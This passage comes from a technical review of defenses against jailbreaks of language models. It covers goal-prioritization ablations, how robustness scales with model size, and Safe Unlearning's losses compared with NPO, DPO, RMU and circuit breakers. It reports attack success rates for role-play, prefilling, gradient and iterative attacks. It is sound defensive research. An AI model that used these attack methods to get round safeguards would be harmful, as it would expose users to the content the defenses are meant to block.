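| Goal prioritization without opposite-ranking examples | 8.0% | 6.4% | 9.5% | 9.0% |
| Full goal prioritization | 6.6% | 5.7% | 6.5% | 7.6% |

Training without internal thoughts more than doubles the attack success rate, from 6.6% to 14.4%. Nearly all of this increase comes from the 19 attacks least like the training data. On those, a model trained on the rankings but not the thoughts did hardly better than one trained on plain refusals. On attention-shifting attacks, both had a rate of 48.8%, so the first model failed to apply the ranking it had learned to these unfamiliar attacks.

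None of the machine-written prompts worked on the model without thoughts. The rankings may have helped, but this model was also trained on every harmful question twice, with opposite answers, and that extra training could be part of the reason.

Leaving out the opposite-ranking examples raised the ASR only to 8.0%, a difference of 14 answers in 1,000. This result fits poorly with the explanation that Zhang and colleagues favor. If they are right that a model needs those examples to take the instruction into account, the model in this ablation never properly learned the ranking. Yet that model, which still wrote thoughts, was almost as robust as the full version.

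Zhang and colleagues tested models with neither rankings nor thoughts (refusal tuning), with rankings alone, and with both. They did not test thoughts alone, which would settle whether the explanation is correct. Even the ablation without opposite examples kept the safety-first instruction in the input and the discussion of priorities in the thoughts.

The prompt version has the same gap. In the preprint, removing the thoughts raised ChatGPT's ASR from 2.0% to 9.9%, and removing the two worked examples raised it to 8.6%. Both reduced prompts still did far better than Self-Reminder, which had an ASR of 28.1%. A ranking with examples therefore greatly lowers ChatGPT's ASR without any written analysis. But one of those examples shows the model refusing a disguised request, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test the ranking by itself.

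Later work from the same group comes closer to testing the effect of reasoning without a stated goal ranking. Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, fine-tuned four models that already reason at length before answering. The training data had 1,000 harmful requests in jailbreak prompts, each with a safe response, plus 100 harmless questions. In one version, the safe responses included a short analysis of whether the request was harmful. In another, they used a checklist of eight kinds of harm, and in a third, they gave a fixed refusal with no reasoning. None stated a ranking of safety and helpfulness, although the instructions for writing the analyses said to refuse harmful requests.

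The rates below are averages over plain questions, persuasive rewordings and an iterative attack, with 50 questions for each.

| Model | Before training | Short analysis | Checklist | Refusal without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.3% | 7.3% | 4.0% | 63.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 60.0% | 6.0% | 7.3% | 34.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.0% | 12.7% | 2.7% | 1.3% |
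| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 52.0% | 1.3% | 2.7% | 26.7% |

For three of the four models, a brief analysis was much more effective than refusals alone, even without an explicit ranking. Qwen3-14B was the exception. Plain refusals gave it the lowest ASR of all, but its score on a coding test also fell from 63.9% to 25.9%. A model that normally reasons before it answers may respond oddly to training on empty reasoning, so the comparison could exaggerate the value of thoughts for a model like Llama 2. Still, the study makes it hard to argue that a stated ranking is necessary.

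These results suggest a different account of why goal prioritization works. When a model writes down what the user is really asking for, it restates the harmful request in plain terms, without the unfamiliar disguise. Refusal training already covers plain requests, so the model refuses. In this account, the model's main problem was recognizing the request, which is closer to what Wei and colleagues called mismatched generalization than to a conflict between goals. This would also explain why the thoughts mattered most for the least familiar attacks.

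Some evidence also favors the ranking, because not all forms of reasoning helped equally. When Zhang, Loye and colleagues trained the smallest model on safe responses copied from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, the average ASR fell only from 63.3% to 38.0%. In many of those responses, the model rejected the harmful request but wavered over whether to go along with the framing, such as a role the user wanted it to play. In a smaller comparison, filtering out every other risky pattern of reasoning didn't reduce the ASR, but removing this wavering as well cut it from 45% to 21%. A rule that safety comes first is one way to stop a model from wavering, so a ranking could improve the reasoning even if it does little by itself. Zhang and colleagues could reply that they always meant the ranking and the reasoning to work together.

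The reduction in jailbreaks does not confirm the explanation behind goal prioritization, because both versions of the method change several things at once. The training experiments also began with models that had no safety training, so they show that goal prioritization is a good way to teach safety, but not that safety-trained models failed because they lacked a ranking of goals. The written analysis probably accounts for most of the protection against unfamiliar attacks, and the separate contribution of the ranking is still unknown.

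### Are stronger models easier to attack and easier to defend?

Zhang and colleagues also argued from their results that more capable models are open to a wider range of attacks because they can understand more complicated requests. These models also respond better to a defense, they argued, because they follow its instructions better.

Their best evidence for this comes from the three sizes of Vicuna, which are more alike than models from different companies. In the preprint, the undefended ASR rose with size, from 57.8% to 64.5% and then 68.2%. With goal prioritization, it fell with size, from 40.0% to 22.4% and then 19.4%. With Self-Reminder, the ASR rose from 43.7% for the smallest model to 56.3% for the largest.

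The wider test supported only half of this. Without the defense, the rates were 57.8%, 59.1% and 54.0%, so the larger models were no easier to attack. With the defense, the rates again fell steadily as model size increased, from 42.9% to 32.5% and 19.1%. The claim that larger models make better use of the prompt therefore has reasonable support, at least within this one family.

Model size may matter here mainly because the prompt is long. Zhang and colleagues compared two newer versions of Vicuna-7B with different context limits. With the defense, the ASR was 33.3% for the version limited to about 4,000 tokens and 27.3% for the one that could handle 16,000. Fine-tuning with goal prioritization needs only a short instruction at the end, and it showed no advantage for the larger model. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 had a slightly higher ASR than the smaller one in the main test and practically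 the same in the wider test.

Comparisons between model families are much weaker evidence. ChatGPT and GPT-4 are more capable than Vicuna, but OpenAI also gave them far more safety training, so either difference could explain their low defended rates. Yu and colleagues illustrate the difference safety training makes. When they tried their 77 human-written jailbreaks on two models with 7 billion parameters, an average of 57 worked per question on Vicuna and fewer than one on Llama-2-7B-Chat. ChatGPT, which is much more capable than either, was in between, at 22.

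The main test gives some support to the claim that stronger models are more exposed, but only for particular attacks. Combination attacks succeeded 26.7% of the time on undefended GPT-4 and at most 5% of the time on every other model, probably because the other models often couldn't decode the request. Across all 50 attacks, GPT-4 had the lowest attack success rate without a defense of the five models in the preprint.

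Larger studies since then give little reason to expect capability alone to make models safer or more vulnerable. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) mostly tested models that classify text, for example as spam or not spam. Without safety training, larger models were not consistently harder to fool, but they learned from fewer examples when trained on attacks. This fits the more modest half of the Tsinghua claim, that larger models can benefit more from a defense. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 pairings of an attacking model with a target and found that stronger targets were generally harder to jailbreak, although the early Llama models were unusually robust exceptions.

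Among leading commercial models, resistance to jailbreaks seems to depend more on the developer's effort than on the model's capability. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies described only a slight tendency for more capable models to resist attacks better. He attributed most of the recent improvement to deliberate investment, such as extra training for robustness and separate classifiers that detect harmful conversations. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, for certain kinds of malicious request experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier. They still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

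## How does Safe Unlearning work?

Goal prioritization works only if the model recognizes a disguised harmful request, whereas Safe Unlearning targets the harmful answer itself. Its training loss has three terms, which make harmful answers unlikely, teach the model to refuse, and preserve its ordinary ability. The first term needs the most care because the obvious way to lower the probability of harmful answers can severely damage the model.

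### Gradient ascent

An unlearning method starts from a forget set, the examples that developers want the model to lose. Most methods also use a retain set, which contains other examples that preserve the model's ordinary ability. Ordinary fine-tuning reduces $-\log P(y \mid x)$, the cross-entropy loss for answer *y* to question *x*. Gradient ascent does the opposite on the forget set. It amounts to minimizing

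$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(y^h_i \mid x_i)$$

where $y^h_i$ is a harmful answer to question $x_i$ and *N* is the number of examples.

This loss has no minimum, because the logarithm falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. Halving a probability of one in a billion reduces the loss by as much as halving a probability of one half, so training keeps pushing just as hard against an answer that the model would never give anyway. Probabilities must sum to one, so whatever the harmful answer loses goes to other text. The loss is the same whether that text is a refusal, a different harmful answer or gibberish.

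Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) call the result "catastrophic collapse" in *Negative Preference Optimization*. They used a test called TOFU, in which a model learns facts about 200 invented authors and then has to forget some of them. When the model had to forget 1% of the data, gradient ascent reached its best forgetting score after six training steps and then deteriorated sharply. The score compares the model with one that never saw the forgotten facts, so a model that produces gibberish scores badly. Adding a loss on the retain set didn't prevent the decline. In *Simplicity Prevails*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) report a similar run in which gradient ascent reduced Llama 2's score for general ability from 0.62 to zero.

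The Tsinghua group had the same trouble in *Safe Unlearning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024). Models trained with gradient ascent answered jailbreaks with repetitive nonsense so often that the group left the method's attack success rates out of its results. The group also tried a cutoff that stops pushing down the probability of harmful answers once their average log probability falls below a threshold. With the threshold at −15, the average still fell to nearly −60, or a chance of about one in 10<sup>26</sup> for a typical token. The cutoff stops the push but doesn't bring the probability back up. A looser threshold left the harmful answers too probable, so the group looked for a push that would weaken by itself.

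### A push that fades

Safe Unlearning uses Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), which Zhang, Lin and colleagues derived from direct preference optimization (DPO), the basis of Goal-Conditioned DPO. The DPO loss compares how much the probabilities of a preferred and a rejected answer have changed relative to a reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before training. In unlearning, the forget set contains only answers to avoid, so Zhang, Lin and colleagues dropped the preferred answer from the formula.

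Let *r* be the probability of a harmful answer under the model in training, divided by its probability under the reference model. What remains of the DPO loss for that answer is

$$\mathcal{L}_h = -\log \sigma(-\beta \log r)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\beta$ is a positive constant. Substituting the definition of $\sigma$ gives a simpler form:

$$\mathcal{L}_h = \log(1 + r^{\beta})$$

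Unlike the loss for gradient ascent, this one cannot fall below zero. Its gradient, which determines how each training step changes the weights, is

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_h = \frac{\beta\, r^{\beta}}{1 + r^{\beta}}\; \nabla \log P(y^h \mid x)$$

The last factor is the gradient for gradient ascent. NPO therefore pushes in the same direction but multiplies the push by a weight that shrinks as *r* falls. Training begins with two identical models, so *r* starts at 1. The table below gives the weight at that point and after the harmful answer has become 100,000 times less probable. The last column shows how much less probable the answer must become before the push drops to a tenth of its initial strength.

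| β | Weight at r = 1 | Weight at r = 0.00001 | Drop in probability that leaves a tenth of the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | about 0.00001 | 19 times |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | about 0.024 | about 6 trillion times |

At *r* = 0.00001, the push has almost disappeared with β = 1, but nearly half of it remains with β = 0.1. A small β thus makes NPO behave much like gradient ascent, and Zhang, Lin and colleagues prove that the two become the same as β approaches zero. Their formula multiplies the loss by 2/β, so the weight always starts at 1. The Tsinghua version leaves this factor out, so changing β also changes the initial strength of the push.

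Zhang, Lin and colleagues also worked out how fast each method moves a model from its starting point, using a simple classifier in place of a language model. The distance grows in proportion to the number of steps with gradient ascent, but with the logarithm of that number with NPO. Roughly speaking, each further tenfold drop in an answer's probability takes ten times as many steps as the one before with NPO at β = 1, while every tenfold drop takes the same number with gradient ascent.

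The Tsinghua group set β to 1 in the 2024 experiments. Their formula uses the probability of the whole answer, but the log probabilities they report make sense only as averages per token. Before unlearning, Vicuna-7B had a perplexity of 3.2 on harmful answers, which is an average log probability of about −1.2 per token. At that rate, the log probability of a whole answer would fall below the −15 threshold within 13 tokens. After Safe Unlearning, the perplexity was 2.8 million. If the training also used averages, *r* and the weight had both fallen to about one in a million by then. Plain gradient ascent raised the perplexity above 10<sup>20</sup>.

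### Problems with measuring from a reference model

The weight in NPO depends on how much an answer's probability has changed relative to its starting value, not on its current probability. Suppose one answer falls from a probability of 0.9 to 0.009 and another from 0.0009 to 0.000009. Both have an *r* of 0.01, so they get the same weight, although the model is still a thousand times more likely to give the first.

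Fan and colleagues, who include three of NPO's four authors, call this "reference model bias". On TOFU, they found that NPO worked better on long answers than short ones, with forgetting scores of 0.81 for the longer half and 0.58 for the shorter half. They also point out that because *r* starts at 1 for every example, the early steps resemble gradient ascent, and the model can lose much of its general ability before the weights decline.

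Their alternative, SimNPO, drops the reference model and divides the log probability of each answer by its length, |*y*|:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimNPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\log \sigma\!\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log P(y^h \mid x)\right)$$

On forgetting 5% of TOFU, this raised the forgetting score from 0.79 to 0.99 and left general ability about the same, at 0.58 compared with 0.57. But a reference model also helps keep the trained model close to the original. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports that models trained with SimNPO often drift away from the original and lose much of their usefulness, even when training includes a loss on the retain set.

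Safe Unlearning keeps the reference model, so its first steps are also close to gradient ascent. It relies on two other losses to limit the damage.

### The refusal loss and the preserving loss

NPO slows the fall in probability but does not specify which responses should become more likely instead. This matters less for the original purpose of unlearning, which is to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain training data, such as someone's private details. A fluent wrong answer can be acceptable for that purpose, and NPO with a retain loss produced such answers about the forgotten authors in TOFU. A developer defending against jailbreaks, however, wants the model to refuse.

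Safe Unlearning therefore adds a refusal loss, which is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on harmful questions paired with refusals. A preserving loss does the same for harmless questions paired with helpful answers. If $y^r$ is a refusal and $y^g$ is a helpful answer, the two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_r = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{harmful}} \log P(y^r \mid x), \qquad \mathcal{L}_g = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{\text{harmless}} \log P(y^g \mid x)$$

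where *N* and *M* are the numbers of examples. The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_g + \theta\,\mathcal{L}_r + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_h$$

The constants θ and α set the weight of refusing and unlearning relative to preserving ordinary ability. Zhang and colleagues set θ to 0.5 and α to 0.3 for Vicuna-7B, and θ to 1.1 and α to 1.0 for Mistral-7B, another open model.

The 2024 training set contained only 100 harmful questions. They came from AdvBench, the list also used for goal prioritization, but this time without any jailbreak prompts. ChatGPT, which was told to explain its reasons if it refused, wrote one refusal for each question. An uncensored version of Llama 3 wrote the harmful answers. The retain set had 500 harmless questions with answers from GPT-4. Training a model with 7 billion parameters took about two hours on four A100 chips.

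If the question about sneaking into a movie theater were in the forget set, training would lower the probability of several responses with tips for getting in without a ticket and raise the probability of a refusal. The model would also train on questions from the retain set so that it keeps answering ordinary requests.

Removing one loss at a time shows why the method needs all three. In the 2025 version of the paper, a model trained without the refusal loss produced nonsense, such as the word "user" repeated, because training had made the harmful answer improbable without teaching the model what to say instead.

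Without the preserving loss, both models got much worse at conversation. Llama-3.1 scored 3.23 out of 10 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.78 for the full method, and Mistral scored 4.13, compared with 5.55. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, hardly changed, falling from 67.4 to 66.3 for Llama-3.1 and from 58.9 to 58.4 for Mistral. Both models evidently kept most of their knowledge but became worse at writing useful replies. One likely reason is that they began refusing harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues warn that a model trained only on the forget set could end up rejecting any question.

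Without the unlearning loss, the method becomes ordinary refusal training. The perplexity of harmful answers for Vicuna-7B then rose only from 3.2 to 3.8, so the model still predicted such text almost as well as before. A refusal and a harmful answer differ from the first few words, so a model can learn to refuse by changing little more than how it opens a reply. If an attacker gets the model past that opening, the rest of the harmful answer is likely to follow. The unlearning loss applies to every token of the harmful answer, including the steps in the middle.

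The balance between the losses also matters. In a test on Vicuna-7B, an α of 0.1 left harmful answers too likely, and jailbreaks succeeded much more often. At 0.7, the model began to repeat itself when it responded to jailbreaks. Values of about 0.3 to 0.5 avoided both problems. The fading weight makes training more stable than gradient ascent, but developers still have to tune the method.

### Why five answers to each question?

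The unlearning loss is computed on specific texts. If the forget set contained only one answer to the theater question, the model could reduce the loss by making that wording improbable and still be able to give the same advice in other words. In the 2024 experiments, Zhang and colleagues therefore had the uncensored model write 20 answers to each harmful question, then kept the five that differed most from the rest.

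They compared each of the 20 answers with the other 19 using BLEU, a score designed for machine translation that counts the word sequences a text shares with reference texts, and chose the five with the lowest scores. If most of the answers recommended a fake ticket in similar words, only one or two of them would probably be kept, leaving room for answers that suggested a disguise or a back door. Because BLEU compares only wording, two answers with the same plan can still count as different.

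There were 500 harmful examples, with five answers to each of 100 questions. Zhang and colleagues found that more answers per question helped when the forget set had only 20 questions, but made little difference with larger sets. This suggests that varied questions can partly replace varied answers, probably because answers to different questions also share phrases and steps.

### How much of this was new?

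Nearly all of the loss came from earlier work. Its unlearning term is NPO, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues had already combined with a loss on the retain set. They also describe a 2023 method by Yao and colleagues with much the same three parts. That method used gradient ascent to lower the probability of unwanted answers, trained the model to give a different answer, and kept the model close to the original on other data. Safe Unlearning replaces gradient ascent with the more stable NPO loss, uses refusals as the different answer, and trains on several varied harmful answers to each question.

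The 2025 version of the paper is therefore right to call Safe Unlearning a light extension and not a main contribution. If such a standard combination of losses can protect against attacks and topics missing from the training data, the reason is more likely to be how models represent harmful answers than any special feature of the method.

### DPO and the gap between two answers

Safe Unlearning trains on refusals and harmful answers to the same questions, which are exactly the pairs that DPO needs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler way to train on human preferences than reinforcement learning. Let $r_s$ be the probability of the refusal relative to the reference model, and $r_h$ the same ratio for the harmful answer. The DPO loss for the pair is

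$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta \log r_s - \beta \log r_h) = \log\!\left(1 + \left(\frac{r_h}{r_s}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

If $r_s$ stays at 1, this becomes the NPO loss. DPO's gradient weight also falls as training succeeds. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing this weighting could make a model degenerate, much as gradient ascent does.

DPO is problematic for safety training because its loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two answers change relative to each other. Suppose that training makes the harmful answer 100,000 times less probable but also halves the probability of the refusal. With β = 1, the loss is about 0.00002, close to its minimum of zero, even though the model has become less likely to refuse and both answers have lost probability to other text. Zhang and colleagues saw DPO reduce the probability of refusals in this way during training,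 and the resulting models sometimes answered jailbreaks with nonsense. The 2025 version also shows that DPO is sensitive to the choice of β.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, explain this through the gradient. DPO multiplies the push toward the refusal and the push away from the harmful answer by the same weight, so once the gap is wide enough, both pushes stop. Their analysis simplifies each answer to a single token, but the weight is also shared for longer answers. In Safe Unlearning, the refusal has its own loss, so the push toward it continues until the refusal itself is very probable.

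To fix the problem, Zhao and colleagues built a method called DOOR from the same parts as Safe Unlearning: refusal training, the NPO loss and a loss on harmless examples. The main difference is that their refusal training puts the beginning of a harmful answer after the question and teaches the model to refuse from there, which prepares it for prefilling attacks. Safe Unlearning doesn't train the model to refuse at that point, but it makes the rest of the harmful answer unlikely.

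### Changing the model's internal states

RMU and circuit breakers, two other methods related to Safe Unlearning, train the model to change its internal states when the text is harmful, rather than working on the probabilities of answers. These states are long lists of numbers, one for each token at each layer, which later layers use to predict what comes next.

RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, comes from Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), who introduced it in *The WMDP Benchmark*, at first under the name CUT. They wanted to remove hazardous knowledge about biology, chemistry and computer security, and wrote 4,157 multiple-choice questions to test whether a model still had it. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) describes the target as a single random direction *u*, fixed before training, multiplied by a constant *c*. If $h(x)$ is the model's internal state at a chosen layer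 and $h_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the state in a frozen copy, the loss has the form

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \lVert h(x_f) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert h(x_r) - h_{\text{ref}}(x_r) \rVert^2$$

where $x_f$ is text from the forget set, $x_r$ is text from the retain set and λ balances the two terms. The first term pulls the states for all harmful text toward the same random point. Later layers then receive nearly the same signal whatever the text is about, so they have little to base an answer on. The second term keeps the states for harmless text where they were. If the method works perfectly, the model should do no better than guessing on the hazardous questions, which have four options each, and score about 25%.

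RMU is still one of the most widely used unlearning methods, according to *Forget What Comes Next* (2026). That paper proposes a less drastic alternative called PINT, which removes from the states only the information about which token comes next.

Circuit breakers use the model's own original state as the point to move away from. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, found that RMU's random target required a lot of tuning to find a good value for the constant. Their preferred loss for harmful text is

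$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CB}} = \max\bigl(0,\ \cos(h(x_f),\, h_{\text{ref}}(x_f))\bigr)$$

The cosine is 1 when the two states point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It starts at 1 because the two models are identical, and training turns the new state away from the old one. Once the states are at right angles, the loss is zero and no longer turns the new state. A separate loss again keeps the states for harmless text close to the original. At the start of training, all the weight is on the loss for harmful text, and it shifts gradually until the two losses count equally at the end.

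The states to be changed appear only when a model writes a harmful answer, so they are hard to produce in a model that already refuses harmful questions. Zou and colleagues therefore deleted the questions from their harmful examples and trained on the answers alone. For Llama 3, they also added refusals to the retain set so that the model would keep refusing plain harmful requests. Safe Unlearning instead keeps the question and lowers the probability of the harmful answer that follows it.

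The table below lists the loss each method applies to harmful examples. Safe Unlearning also has a refusal loss, and most of the methods add a loss on harmless examples.

| Method | Loss on harmful examples | When the push ends |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | $\log P(y^h \mid x)$ | Never |
| NPO, Safe Unlearning | $\log(1 + r_h^{\beta})$ | It fades as the harmful answer becomes improbable |
| DPO | $\log(1 + (r_h/r_s)^{\beta})$ | It fades as the gap between refusal and harmful answer widens |
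| RMU | $\lVert h - c\,u \rVert^2$ | When the internal state reaches the random target |
| Circuit breakers | $\max(0, \cos(h, h_{\text{ref}}))$ | When the state is at a right angle to the original |

Zou and colleagues had published almost the same argument for their own method a month before the Tsinghua group. They reasoned that the internal states behind a harmful answer do not depend on the attack that produced it, so a developer needs to cover a well-defined set of harmful outputs rather than every possible input.

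In practice, both groups could train on only a small sample of those outputs. Safe Unlearning does not directly change the probability of answers outside its forget set, so any protection against other harmful answers has to come from the effect spreading beyond the 100 training questions.

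## What did unlearning achieve, and why did it spread to harms absent from training?

In their 2024 study, Zhang and colleagues applied unlearning to Vicuna-7B using 20 harmful questions and no jailbreak prompts. This reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of jailbreaks on new questions from 82.6% to 7.7%. With 100 training questions, the rate was 4.4%. Later experiments on other models gave similar results, so the protection seems to spread beyond the training questions. The reason is less certain, but the best-supported explanation is that a model produces very different harmful answers in much the same way, so training against some of them weakens the others too.

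### The 2024 results

Zhang and colleagues tested each model with 20 fixed jailbreak prompts. Eight were machine-written variations on human jailbreaks, and most of the others used role play, claimed special permission or shifted the model's attention. They combined these prompts with the 100 training questions, rewordings of those questions, and 317 new questions, of which 100 came from the *GPTFUZZER* study and 217 from a collection called WildAttack. Including each question asked without a jailbreak prompt, this made 10,857 attempts per model. ShieldLM, a classifier from the same group, judged the answers. It was about 93% accurate on jailbreak answers from the *GPTFUZZER* study.

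The table below gives results for the 100 *GPTFUZZER* questions. "Any attack" is the share of questions that got an unsafe answer in at least one of 21 versions, plain or disguised.

| Training | Vicuna-7B, ASR | Vicuna-7B, any attack | Mistral-7B, ASR | Mistral-7B, any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.6% | 100% | 79.8% | 100% |
| Refusal tuning | 68.6% | 100% | 38.5% | 100% |
| DPO | 11.9% | 87% | 14.5% | 88% |
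| Gradient ascent with a cutoff | 6.1% | 55% | 11.3% | 77% |
| Safe Unlearning | 4.4% | 45% | 6.9% | 70% |

Refusal tuning here means Safe Unlearning without the unlearning loss. Both methods used the same questions, refusals and harmless examples, so the drop from 68.6% to 4.4% on Vicuna comes from the unlearning loss, which trains the model against harmful answers. The refusal-tuned models answered at most 1% of these new questions when they were asked plainly. They had learned to refuse harmful questions in general, but still answered some that were disguised.

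Unlearning protected the models less on new questions than on the training questions, where the attack success rate (ASR) was 1.4% for Vicuna and 2.0% for Mistral, but most of the benefit carried over. Results on the WildAttack questions were similar, with an ASR of 5.2% for Vicuna and 5.7% for Mistral.

These results would be weak evidence of spread if the test questions closely resembled the training questions. To check, the researchers used a program that turns each question into a list of numbers and measures how similar the lists are. For the smallest training set, which has 20 questions, the average similarity was 0.43 among the training questions and 0.26 to 0.28 between training and test questions. The researchers also read the questions and judged that 6.0% of the *GPTFUZZER* questions and 7.8% of the WildAttack questions resembled one in training. These are too few to explain the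 result with 20 training questions. The larger set of 100 probably overlaps more with the test questions, so the result with 20 is better evidence of spread, even though its ASR is higher.

Zhang and colleagues also compared their method with Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta fine-tuned on about 100,000 safety examples before applying RLHF. Its ASR on the same new questions was 38.0%, or 21.9% with a system prompt about safety. Vicuna trained with their method on 20 harmful questions had a lower ASR than Llama 2 with or without the prompt. Even after its safety training, Llama 2 had a perplexity of 3.1 on harmful answers, slightly below the 3.4 of undefended Vicuna, which means it assigned those answers about as high a probability.

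The group conjectures that RLHF came too late to change this. RLHF penalizes a model only for answers it produces during training. Once a model has learned to refuse, it rarely produces a harmful answer, so there is little to penalize and the harmful text stays probable. Safe Unlearning avoids this problem by training on harmful answers from another model. The explanation is plausible, but the comparison can't confirm it, because Meta's training differed from the group's in many other ways.

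The group also ran a new gradient search against each trained model to find added text that would work on many questions at once. On new questions, the resulting text worked 54% of the time on Vicuna after refusal tuning, 30% after DPO and 1% after Safe Unlearning. For Mistral, the rates were 68%, 32% and 2%.

The search is designed to make the model begin its answer with "Sure". After Safe Unlearning, the model often refused anyway. In other cases it began with "Sure" and a phrase announcing the harmful answer but then refused, so the training had evidently changed more than the first few words of its answers.

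### One success is enough

Of the 100 new questions, 45 had at least one version that worked on Vicuna and 70 had at least one that worked on Mistral, so an attack success rate (ASR) of 4.4% does not mean the problem is solved.

After Safe Unlearning, 4.4% of the 2,000 disguised attempts on Vicuna still succeeded. That is 88 unsafe answers, or about two for each of the 45 questions. Mistral also averaged about two per question. Before training, 16 or 17 of the 20 disguises worked on a typical question. Safe Unlearning therefore made a working disguise much harder to find, but for many questions, a fairly small collection of public jailbreaks still contained one.

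Zhang and colleagues reply that these figures overstate the true rate of unsafe answers, perhaps considerably, because many of the answers marked unsafe only express agreement and never describe a specific harmful action. They give examples of such answers but no count.

The reply is worth taking seriously because the any-attack measure magnifies false alarms as well as real successes. If a judge wrongly flagged 2% of safe answers, independently each time, then over 21 attempts it would flag at least one answer for about 35% of the questions, even if the model never wrote anything harmful. ShieldLM flagged none of the answers to plain new questions after Safe Unlearning, so it can handle an ordinary refusal, but an answer that agrees cheerfully and then says nothing useful is harder to classify.

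The real share of questions with a usable harmful answer is thus probably below 45% for Vicuna and 70% for Mistral, but how far below is unknown. The measure is still useful for comparing methods, and it shows that refusal tuning achieved little, since all 100 questions still had at least one version that worked.

### The 2025 results

For the 2025 version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues did more than 100 experimental runs. They report that unlearning-based methods can cut the attack success rate on unseen questions from over 70% to under 10% with 100 training examples. They mainly used Llama-3.1-8B and a newer version of Mistral-7B, and drew both the training and test questions from HarmBench.

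The main comparison covered refusal tuning, DPO, RMU, circuit breakers and Safe Unlearning. Circuit breakers did about as well as Safe Unlearning. Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *JPU*, also found the two defenses within 2.3 percentage points of each other in all their main tests. Circuit breakers don't use the NPO loss, so the spread to harms absent from training can't depend on it.

Zhang and colleagues also tested three sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model family from Alibaba. The table shows the ASR for hand-written jailbreaks, a gradient attack and a prefilling attack, along with the perplexity of harmful answers.

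| Model | Training | Hand-written | Gradient | Prefilling | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | No defense | 45.5% | 65% | 75% | 2.00 |
| | Refusal tuning | 40.1% | 63% | 76% | 2.01 |
| | Safe Unlearning | 0.6% | 4% | 0% | 260 trillion |
| Qwen2.5-14B | No defense | 43.5% | 59% | 86% | 1.94 |
| | Refusal tuning | 22.7% | 64% | 89% | 1.93 |
| | Safe Unlearning | 0.2% | 5% | 0% | 5.7 billion |
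| Qwen2.5-32B | No defense | 42.7% | 53% | 90% | 1.94 |
| | Refusal tuning | 22.9% | 62% | 91% | 1.94 |
| | Safe Unlearning | 0.2% | 1% | 0% | 280 million |

Safe Unlearning worked about equally well at all three sizes, so the 2024 results were not limited to small, weakly trained models. The most informative results came from prefilling attacks, where Safe Unlearning stopped every attempt and refusal tuning, which mainly changes how a reply begins, gave no protection.

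Safe Unlearning also lowered the success rates of two other attacks on Llama-3.1 and Mistral. The automatic method from *GPTFUZZER* fell to 1% on both models. DRA, which hides the harmful question and has the model reconstruct it, fell from about 75% on each model to 7% on Llama-3.1 and 14% on Mistral.

PAIR, an iterative attack, still succeeded 26% of the time on one of the two main models and 15% on the other after unlearning, so the low average success rates on fixed prompts don't carry over to every attack. One possible reason is that an attacker who can revise the request may also be able to change what kind of answer it calls for, and unlearning would protect less against answers unlike those in the forget set.

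The researchers made the "no defense" models by tuning the released models on harmless data, which they acknowledge can by itself weaken a model's safety training. Some of the drop from over 70% to under 10% may therefore come from repairing damage that this tuning caused, especially for Llama-3.1, which Meta had trained to refuse. Refusal tuning is a fairer baseline. It had little success on Llama-3.1, where the *GPTFUZZER* attack worked 48% of the time after refusal tuning and 39% of the time with "no defense". That difference could be chance, since the test had only 100 questions. Unlearning reduced the rate to 1%, and chance can't plausibly explain a drop that large from either baseline.

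### Improbable answers to questions not in training

Unlike the ASR, which counts successful attacks, perplexity can show whether harmful answers have become improbable or the model is simply better at refusing. After Safe Unlearning, Vicuna's perplexity on harmful answers to the new *GPTFUZZER* questions rose from 3.4 to about 110,000, and Mistral's rose from 3.7 to 48 million, although none of those answers had been in training. Refusal tuning left both models' perplexity between 3 and 4.

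Perplexity also helps explain the prefilling results. It is calculated for each word given the words before it, so a high value on a harmful answer means the model is unlikely to continue that answer even when its opening is already written.

Zhang and colleagues conclude from their comparisons that a defense has to make harmful answers sufficiently improbable. Methods that barely changed the perplexity of those answers left the models much more vulnerable, but beyond some point, higher perplexity didn't mean more protection. For Vicuna, gradient ascent with a cutoff reached a perplexity of 860 million on the new questions and still had a slightly higher ASR than Safe Unlearning. The smallest Qwen model had a perplexity almost a million times that of the largest, and its ASR was no lower.

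The same uncensored version of Llama 3 wrote both the harmful answers used for training and those used to measure perplexity, so some of the rise in perplexity may reflect that model's phrasing rather than harmful content. Measuring perplexity on harmful answers written by another model or by people would help separate the two. The ASR doesn't have this weakness because the judge scores the defended model's own answers, so the spread to new questions can't be due only to one writer's style.

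### Shared steps and phrases

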